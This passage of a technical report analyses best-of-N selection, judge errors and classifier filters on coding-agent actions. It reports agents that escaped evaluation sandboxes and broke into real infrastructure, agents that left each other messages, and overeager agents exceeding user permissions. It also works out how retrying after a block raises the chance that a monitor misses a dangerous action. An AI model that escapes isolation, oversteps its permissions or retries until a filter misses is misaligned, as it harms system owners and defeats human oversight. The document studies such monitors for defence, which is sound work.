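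### Measured effects of temperature

Of the ways to widen the range of candidates, raising the temperature is the easiest to study. Broadwater drew 100 answers per prompt from Gemma-3N-E4B, a small model, at each of three temperatures.

| Temperature | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 6.8% |
| 1.0 | 7.6% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 removed just over a quarter of the failures. This effect is modest, but the bell-curve calculation predicts a much larger one for rarer dangers. The result comes from one model, and drawing 100 samples per prompt doesn't make up for a limited choice of prompts.

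Raising the temperature changes a model's consistency more than its average behavior. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models given the same prompt again switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that at temperature 2, 43% of one model's answers to prompts it would normally refuse departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began like a known refusal.

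The average rate of harmful answers can stay the same while those answers spread to more prompts. In the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average stayed near 20% at most temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature. Many prompts that had often produced harmful answers did so less often, while others went from almost never producing them to producing them occasionally.

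A simplified case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 never do. At a high temperature, those 20 fail 80% of the time and the other 80 fail 5% of the time. The average failure rate is 20% at both temperatures.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are harmful | 20% | 20% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 | 20% | 94% |
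| Prompts with no safe answer in 49 | 20% | practically 0 |

A system that uses one random candidate is equally risky at both temperatures. With 49 candidates, the effect of raising the temperature depends on the filter, as with any increase in variety. A developer who measured only the average would see no difference between the two temperatures.

The extra failures that varied samples reveal can also be useful: Hajra and colleagues found that they give better material for safety training.

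### Mistakes by the judge

The judge that decides which of these thousands of answers are harmful is usually software. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge matters. They gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B and drew 100 answers to each. A request counted as a failure if the judge found at least one of its 100 answers harmful.

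| Judge | Requests counted as failures |
|---|---|
| Search for standard refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic judges had reported 0%. The phrase search did worst with 100 answers because it counts anything that isn't a refusal, including nonsense. Even the lowest figure supports the main finding that a single refusal doesn't show a model will always refuse, although the manual check relied on one person's judgment.

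Drawing more answers raises the chance of at least one false alarm from the judge, just as it raises the chance of at least one failure from the model. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39.5% of the time, and at least one of 100 63% of the time.

This raises a doubt about the results of Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 answers per request. A judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63% of requests. Their judge appears to have done better. It flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, and even if all of those were false alarms, its rate would be about one in 50,000. If the judge errs equally often on both models, which may not be true, most of the 74% of requests it flagged for Llama-3.1-8B would still be genuine.

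Chouldechova and colleagues show why that assumption matters. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But its estimated rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar distortion in practice. Correcting for answers wrongly flagged as harmful moved one test method from the highest failure rate to the lowest.

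For single answers, the correction is simple algebra. If h is the true harm share, m the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = (1 − m)h + f(1 − h)

With a true share of 0.1%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the judge reports 1.09%, eleven times the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for the true rate:

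h = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

This correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones, because it depends on the difference between the measured rate and f, which is small when failures are rare. If the true harm share is 0.1% and f is 1%, a developer who believes f is 0.9% will get a corrected share of 0.21%, about twice the true value, and one who believes f is 1.1% will get a negative share. To estimate a harm share of 0.1% to within about a fifth, people would have to label roughly 250,000 harmless answers just to measure f.

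It takes much less work to have people check only the answers the judge flags. In 100,000 answers with the same rates, the judge flags 1,089, of which 90 are harmful. Checking those removes the false alarms and leaves an estimate of 0.09%, which is slightly low because the judge misses 10 harmful answers.

Misses are harder to correct for, since nobody looks at the answers the judge passes. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful candidates, 3,000 clean draws bound the harm share at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. But a judge, like a filter, can miss nearly all candidates of an unusual kind, and then a clean test gives no information about them. The worst judge is the filter the system already uses. If a developer used the project's own test suite to judge fixes for the logout test, every copy of fix D would pass, and 3,000 clean results would not show how often the generator leaves sessions open.

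## When the candidates are an agent's actions

A dangerous fix for the logout test does no harm while it is unused in the pool. But an AI agent also runs commands, edits files and contacts other computers, and those actions take effect as soon as the agent carries them out. A filter can judge an action before it runs, without seeing the result, or wait to see the result, when it is too late to prevent the action.

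### Filtering before or after the action runs

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can pass a proposed command through a filter that either lets it run or blocks it. A proposed command is only text, so a system could generate eight for its next step and discard seven at no risk. The weakness of this design is that the filter has to predict what a command will do.

Systems that run several attempts in parallel choose among them afterwards. Each agent edits the code, runs the tests and reports, and then the filter picks the best result. The filter has far more evidence by then, but every agent has already carried out all its actions. If one agent got the logout test to pass by resetting a database that the whole team uses, rejecting its code won't restore the data.

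If the attempts are independent, the coverage formula also gives the chance that at least one of them does lasting harm while it runs, whichever one the filter picks. The table assumes eight attempts. In the second row, harmful attempts are ten times as common because the prompt asks for unconventional approaches.

| Harmful attempts | Chance of lasting harm, no isolation | Isolation contains 99% of the harm |
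|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08% |

Trying a wider range of candidates carries little risk only while the candidates have no outside effects, so developers run agents in isolated environments. Cursor makes separate copies of a project, which protect the main code but not a shared database. A *sandbox* goes further by restricting which files and networks a program can reach. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a manual page for Claude Code, permission checks decide whether the agent must ask before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. The manual requires a container or a virtual machine for unattended runs with the checks turned off.

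Isolation also leaves the filter fewer actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and blocked seven.

### When isolation fails

Isolation failed in several tests in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations that the company ran in July in sandboxes it had meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI had intended only to score the agents' attempts, but the agents got out and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

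The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent, but these agents' attempts weren't. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, so one agent's discovery changed what the others were likely to try. Some agents also turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on a task. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A system that resamples until something passes spends the most attempts on such hard tasks.

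The evaluations ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also applied its action filter to some of the recorded runs, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search through 141,006 runs. In six of them, its model Claude gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and for most of each run Claude reasoned as if the real systems were part of the exercise. Someone reading 3,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 12% chance of seeing any of the six.

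That search missed some sessions. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that those sessions later led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January, and that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. SecurityWeek reports that the January run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. OpenAI has also disclosed two unsanctioned actions by its model GPT-5.6 Sol during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

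### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's *auto mode* is an unusually well-documented filter for an agent's actions. It replaces most of the permission prompts that a user would otherwise answer. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, since developers can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model.

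The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. It also doesn't see the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions. But this means the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

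The check has two stages. A fast yes-or-no judgment errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons at length about whatever that judgment flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms, 10,000 routine actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

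The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the dangerous actions that the fast stage caught. By the residual-risk formula, the fast stage alone divides the odds that an action is harmful by about 14, and the full system divides them by about 6. Anthropic accepted more than twice the risk per approved action to cut interruptions to about one-twentieth, which is reasonable if users would otherwise turn the checks off.

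With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases were also found because an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that looked harmless to everyone, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those. The figure for synthetic leaks is more precise but less informative about ordinary work.

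All 52 were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a request like "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Human reviewers

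Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March figures, and 97% according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate could reflect good judgment. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

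| | Stopped by the classifier | Passed by the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the tester | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Approved by the tester | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

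Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two filters tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study probably understates what a careful developer would catch. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a destroyed file would have had no consequences for them. The study also compared a classifier with people who answered prompts all session, and a person who saw only rare, serious requests might do much better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

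Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default on several plans. It separately analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

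Anthropic also paid outside companies for tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks that helped Anthropic improve the classifier, whose miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid instructions in material that the agent reads. It tried 72 of these attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of a filter is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time without Codex's filter and 5.8% of the time with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of that filter.

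### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

The first independent evaluation gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software-maintenance tasks whose wording left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

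In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three filters missed 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorized actions, respectively. None blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

The filters often had no access to the rules that the actions broke. One task asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. The researchers therefore submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits.

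| Filter | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. Using a stronger model as the filter didn't help. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused every request for detailed reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of 224 authorized actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

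Yang and colleagues tested nine models as filters and found that adding the output of earlier commands helped only when the request stated the agent's limits. It cut misses from 9% to 2% for those requests but left them at about 60% for the original requests. Knowing who owns a file, for example, is useful only if the filter also knows whose files the agent may delete. Adding context may not always be safe, since Anthropic had found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and command output.

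Stating the limits in the request had its largest effect on the agents. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with unauthorized changes, as did 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When the agents started again with the limits in the request, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. The added sentence narrowed the range of proposals by removing the unauthorized ones, so the filter had none to miss. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so real users will rarely state them as completely.

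These results are compatible with the 17% that Anthropic reported, because the benchmark uses deliberately ambiguous requests, while the 52 real cases came from ordinary work. Both research groups also judged few actions (24 unauthorized ones for Claude Code in the November test). A developer can't take either figure as the miss rate for a particular project without knowing how clearly its users state what they want.

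### A blocked agent that tries again

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. Its next attempt is in effect another candidate. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. If no user is present, the run ends. According to Anthropic's manual, any allowed action resets the count of blocks in a row but not the session total.

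OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes similar limits for Codex, which stops after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Suppose an agent keeps attempting something dangerous, and the filter misses each attempt independently at the same rate. If the miss rate is 17%, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Trębacz and colleagues measured a miss rate of 9.7% for OpenAI's filter on synthetic overeager actions. At that rate, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 26% for three attempts and 64% for ten.

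Pausing after three blocks makes sense because, if false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen only once in about 16 million sets of three actions. But false alarms cluster when a harmless task needs a command that the classifier tends to block, so some pauses will be unnecessary.

The pause protects users only if they then make a good decision. In 57% of cases, the persistent agent in this example is blocked three times and auto mode asks the user. If users approved dangerous commands as often as the paid testers did, the action would go ahead in 92% of cases overall. A prompt that follows three blocks probably gets more attention than a routine one, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

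### Safer paths and persistent agents

The 43% and 98% figures apply if every retry is as dangerous as the first attempt, but the instruction to find a safer path is meant to prevent that. Let d be the probability that an agent makes another dangerous attempt after one is blocked, and suppose that otherwise it gives up the dangerous goal. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that a dangerous action eventually runs is as follows.

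| Chance of another dangerous attempt (d) | Limit of three attempts | Limit of twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 98% |
| 90% | 39% | 67% |
| 50% | 27% | 29% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% |

If the instruction works half the time, the limit hardly matters, because few agents reach it. But for a very persistent agent, the difference between a limit of three and a limit of twenty is large.

There is some evidence that agents change course when blocked. In the OpenAI snapshot, the agent continued by a safer route after four of the seven blocks and asked the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its blocks. The form of the filter's message also matters. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When the filter explained which rule an action had broken,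 instead of only refusing it, the agents repeated blocked actions less often and corrected 48 actions, up from 34.

However, these recovery rates may be weak evidence about dangerous actions, because most blocks are false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, auto mode's error rates imply about 40 false alarms for each dangerous action, blocked or not. Finding another way to do something harmless counts as a recovery. A second attempt that was just as dangerous but got past the filter might also count, depending on who judged the solution acceptable.

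Agents also differ in persistence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and reports blocked requests in only 5 of 90 steps, all by the same agent. In one of those steps, the filter blocked the agent's requests seven times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger change between generations of models. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a newer one, trained for very long tasks, often kept trying. The top rows of the table are more realistic for such a model.

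The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If an agent submits the same action again, the verdicts are probably related. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of passing, as Han does for a series of filters. Suppose half of the dangerous actions pass 2% of the time and the other half pass 32% of the time. The average is still 17%, but three attempts at the same action succeed 37% of the time and twenty succeed 67% of the time, both lower than if misses were independent. If every action either always passed or never did, the figure would stay at 17% however many times the agent retried.

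Real verdicts fall between those extremes. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's filter judge the same 24 unauthorized actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Whether the filter blocks an action therefore depends partly on chance, and an identical request might pass another time.

A retry may differ from the first attempt, though, because the agent has read the reason for the block. Its next proposal may be safer, or it may only be more likely to pass the filter. If the miss rate rose from 17% on the first attempt to 30% on the second and 40% on the third, an agent that kept proposing dangerous actions would get one through 65% of the time. Assuming independence would then understate the risk. None of these studies measured the miss rate on retries, which a developer would need to know.

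Retries add no risk if the filter never misses a harmful action. Sankar and colleagues wrote fixed rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the filter enforces them. It let through no call that the rules forbid, however often the agents tried. The guarantee covers only what the rules specify, and strict rules can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. In separate tests, agents' success on such tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% when the researchers allowed them only to read data.

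### Long tasks and parallel agents

A small risk per action adds up over a long task. Suppose each action that reaches the filter has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and the agent doesn't retry after a block.

| Actions checked | Dangerous action runs, no filter | Dangerous action runs, 17% misses | Expected false alarms at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.17% | 0.4 |
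| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 16% | 40 |

To keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 actions, the filter's miss rate would have to be about 1%. It would have to be even lower if agents kept trying. If every agent made three equally dangerous attempts before stopping, the risk over 1,000 actions would be 4.2% instead of 1.7%. If dangerous actions cluster in a few tasks, fewer tasks go wrong than the table shows, but those tasks may go wrong repeatedly.

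False alarms also add up. At a rate of 0.4%, a session reaches auto mode's limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average, even if the agent does nothing dangerous. On very long tasks, the limit interrupts well-behaved agents as well as persistent ones, and users could get used to approving the resulting prompts without much thought.

The table also treats each action as either dangerous or safe by itself. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and those they missed were minor. Known failures are an easier test than new ones,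 especially since OpenAI had used such failures to improve the model and its safeguards.

Eight parallel attempts with 1,000 checked actions each create 8,000 chances for something to go wrong. The risk in the example rises from 1.7% to 13%, even if the system uses only one of the results. Auto mode's limits apply to each session separately, so a developer who runs eight sessions also needs to watch the total number of blocks.

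According to Anthropic, the self-driving technology company Nuro already runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Reviewing the finished code can catch a bad fix, but it doesn't prevent or undo actions that affected other systems overnight.

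Agents that work as a team need extra checks, because one agent's instructions can make another's actions look authorized. In Claude Code, a main agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent, which receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's request. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them. When the subagent finishes, its actions have already run, but the classifier reviews them all and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

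## Setting the diversity and limiting the selection

A developer should widen the range of candidates only while the extra successes are worth more than the extra harm. Count a task as a success if the system uses a good candidate, and let L be the loss from one harmful output, measured in successes. Widening is worthwhile if

increase in success rate > L × increase in residual risk

The break-even loss is therefore the increase in the success rate divided by the increase in residual risk. Suppose widening adds two percentage points to the success rate. The risks in the table come from the first example of an accept-or-reject filter, where the residual risk was 1 in 19,000 (about 0.005%) before widening.

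| Residual risk after widening | Widening is worthwhile if one harm costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,900 (about 0.05%) | 42 successes |
| 1 in 470 (about 0.2%) | 10 successes |

In the second row, the filter also misses more of the harmful candidates. If one harmful output is as bad as losing 20 successes, the right decision depends on the filter's miss rate, which the developer may not have measured.

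The developer has to weigh the benefit and harm of each widening separately. Suppose a moderate widening raises the success rate from 70% to 71.5% and the risk of harm from 0.005% to 0.02%, and a further widening raises them to 72% and 0.05%. If one harm cancels out the benefit of 20 successes, the first widening gains 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.3, while the second gains 0.5 and loses 0.6. The developer should therefore stop after the first. Comparing only the narrowest and widest settings would make the widest look worthwhile, because it gains 2 points and loses 0.9 overall.

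### Losses that end the project

An average is a good guide when losses are small enough for later successes to make up for them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that maximizing expected utility can mean accepting a significant chance of a bad outcome in return for a high average. The opposite extreme, avoiding all action, is safe but useless.

Suppose one harmful output would end the project, for instance by destroying the only copy of a company's data. The expected number of successes before that happens is the success rate divided by the risk per task. This is about 13,300 with a 70% success rate and a risk of 1 in 19,000, but about 1,400 with a 72% success rate and a risk of 1 in 1,900. The chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a harmful output is 59% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

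For losses like this, a developer can first set a limit on the total risk and then apply the break-even rule only to settings within that limit. A limit of 1% over 10,000 tasks allows a risk of one in a million per task. Even the narrow system in this example has about fifty times that risk, so adjusting the diversity would not be enough to meet the limit.

### Quantilizers

A developer can also limit how strongly the filter favours high scores. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to do this, called a *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the possible candidates by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (here q is not the harm share), in proportion to their original probabilities. The expected harm is at most ten times that of the proposal distribution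 when q is 10%, and at most a hundred times when q is 1%.

The proof takes two steps. Let D(x) be the probability of candidate x under the proposal distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so rescaling it to 1 divides each probability in it by q. Candidates below the cut-off get zero, and one that straddles it gets less than D(x)/q. For every candidate, then,

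Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the harm from candidate x, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all candidates gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the proposal distribution

The proof doesn't use the scores, so the limit holds even if the filter gives the most harmful candidates the highest scores.

The bound also holds for a finite pool. If the system draws N candidates and picks at random from the k with the highest scores, the expected harm is at most N/k times that of a single unfiltered candidate. Best-of-N is the case where k is 1. Suppose 0.01% of candidates are harmful and outscore all others. Best-of-1,000 then picks a harmful candidate 9.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random pick from the top 100.

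Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. A method that made any candidate more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally would break the limit, because all the harm might be in that candidate. The best method therefore raises the top-scoring candidates to exactly 1/q times their original probability until the probabilities add up to 1.

### A limit that moves with the distribution

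The quantilizer's limit on harm is relative to the harm in the proposal distribution, so widening the distribution can loosen the limit. In the earlier example, the filter ranks a few harmful candidates first and excellent ones second. Harmful candidates make up 0.01% of the narrow distribution and 0.1% of the wide one, and excellent candidates make up 1% and 5%.

| Distribution | Top fraction | Harmful candidate used | Excellent candidate used |
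|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Wide | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Wide | 100% | 0.1% | 5% |

After widening the distribution, the developer has to stop selecting altogether to bring the risk back to 0.1%, and excellent outputs are then half as common as with the narrow distribution. The wide distribution would have been better at equal risk if widening had increased excellent candidates by a larger factor than harmful ones.

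MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of distribution. One suggestion is to weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. That might exclude bizarre actions, but it would also make good but unusual ones rare.

### Objections to quantilizers

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make a series of decisions. Suppose an agent does harm only if it copies a password file into a project folder and later publishes that folder. If each step has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, both happen once in a million runs. With q at 10% for each step, each step could become ten times as likely, and the combination a hundred times as likely. Harm that requires k particular steps can become up to (1/q)^k times as likely. The developer could restore the limit of ten by ranking complete plans instead of single steps, but the system would then have to generate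 whole plans and predict their results.

Another objection is that a quantilizer can lose the hidden good that ordinary actions do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into a part the proxy score measures and a hidden part. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. Their average hidden value is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 50% picks only harmful actions. All the benefit is lost, even though the limit on harm still holds because expected harm has only doubled, from 50 to 100. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the original distribution guarantees a minimum expected value.

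Power and safety also conflict directly. To have a good chance of using a solution that turns up once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs q near one in a million, which could make harm a million times as common.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, in which networks learned to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of human play. In all three, quantilizers achieved a better true score than a system trained to maximize the proxy score. Compared with imitating all the recordings, a quantilizer with q at 1% did much better in a game about hopping forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving game and in pinball. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The networks only approximated a true quantilizer, and there were just 380 recordings of pinball, so these results are better evidence about imitation from limited data than about the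 theorem.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and picks one at random. A candidate with score r is picked with probability proportional to exp(λr), which is the softmax formula again, applied to whole candidates. When λ is zero, every candidate in the pool has the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches best-of-N. For a pool of four with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, a λ of 5 gives probabilities of about 1%, 5%, 36% and 59%.

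Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the proposal distribution is at most the logarithm of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−λ))

The same expression limits how many times more common any single candidate can become. With λ at 3, the limit is 15.5 for a pool of 64 and never exceeds about 20, however large the pool. Unlike best-of-N, this gives some protection against rare harm.

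The developer must choose λ, and the best value depends on the filter's accuracy. Aminian and colleagues had a small model answer prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, then used a language model to judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model as the filter, best-of-N got worse in large pools, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. But average harmlessness scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 in every setting with the weak filter, and reached about 0.85 with a strong one. Replacing the filter therefore mattered far more than softening the selection. The experiment measured only average harmlessness, which could improve while the worst answers became more common.

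### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which makes the size of the pool random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and uses the one with the highest score. The resulting output distribution is very close to the one with the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence, and the developer has to set only μ. Averaging the factor-N bound over the pool sizes shows that no candidate can become more than μ + 1 times as common as it was before selection. Since μ + 1 is also the average pool size, the limit on rare harm is the same as for best-of-N with a fixed pool of that size.

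The researchers set μ, λ or N with an algorithm called *HedgeTune*. It needs a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true values. The true values might come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks, calculates how the average true value of the output would change if selection became slightly stronger, and looks for the setting where that change is zero. For soft best-of-N, at this setting, outputs with higher ranks no longer tend to have higher true values.

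Suppose a candidate at rank u has a true value of u − u^99, which rises over most of the ranking and then drops to zero at the very top. The average true value of the output is 0.49 with one candidate, 0.82 with ten and 0.49 again with a hundred. HedgeTune would choose ten.

In the experiment with the rigged proxy score, HedgeTune found the best settings for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. With the small trained reward models, a well-chosen setting let all three methods avoid the decline. Khalaf and colleagues note that a developer who has only preference data and no true values can still find a good setting through an ordinary search. When the proxy score was always at odds with true value, the best λ was zero, which means picking a candidate at random. However, HedgeTune relies on true value having at most one turning point, and true value can rise, fall and rise again. HedgeTune might then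 return a low point or the lower of two peaks, so a developer should plot the whole curve.

HedgeTune also can't account for harms that are missing from its sample. If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and in that case HedgeTune will set the selection pressure as if such candidates didn't exist.

### InferenceTimePessimism

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the amount of computing from the selection pressure. Its strength depends on a number β, with smaller values favouring high scores more. The method works as follows:

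1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (score − cut-off)/β, or zero if it scores below the cut-off, and choose the cut-off so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through a second batch of candidates, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Use the first accepted candidate, or an extra random one if none is accepted.

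If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. A candidate with a score of 1 becomes ten times as common, one with 0.9 becomes five times as common, and candidates below 0.8 disappear. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these factors. In general, no candidate can become more than about B/β times as common, where B is the highest possible score.

With the right β, the method's average shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² is the filter's average squared error. No method can guarantee a better bound, except by a constant factor. But the right β is roughly ε/√C, and a developer rarely knows ε or C.

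That choice of β can also be dangerous when harmful candidates are rare, because it allows strong selection whenever the filter is accurate on average, even if the filter's few large errors are all on harmful candidates. For example, if ε² is 0.0001 and C is 10, β is about 0.003, so some candidates can become up to about 300 times as common.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N, with up to 8,192 candidates for each and the β that worked best. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small model, using the smallest and largest of four reward models.

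| Benchmark | Small reward model: best-of-N | Small: pessimism | Large reward model: best-of-N | Large: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
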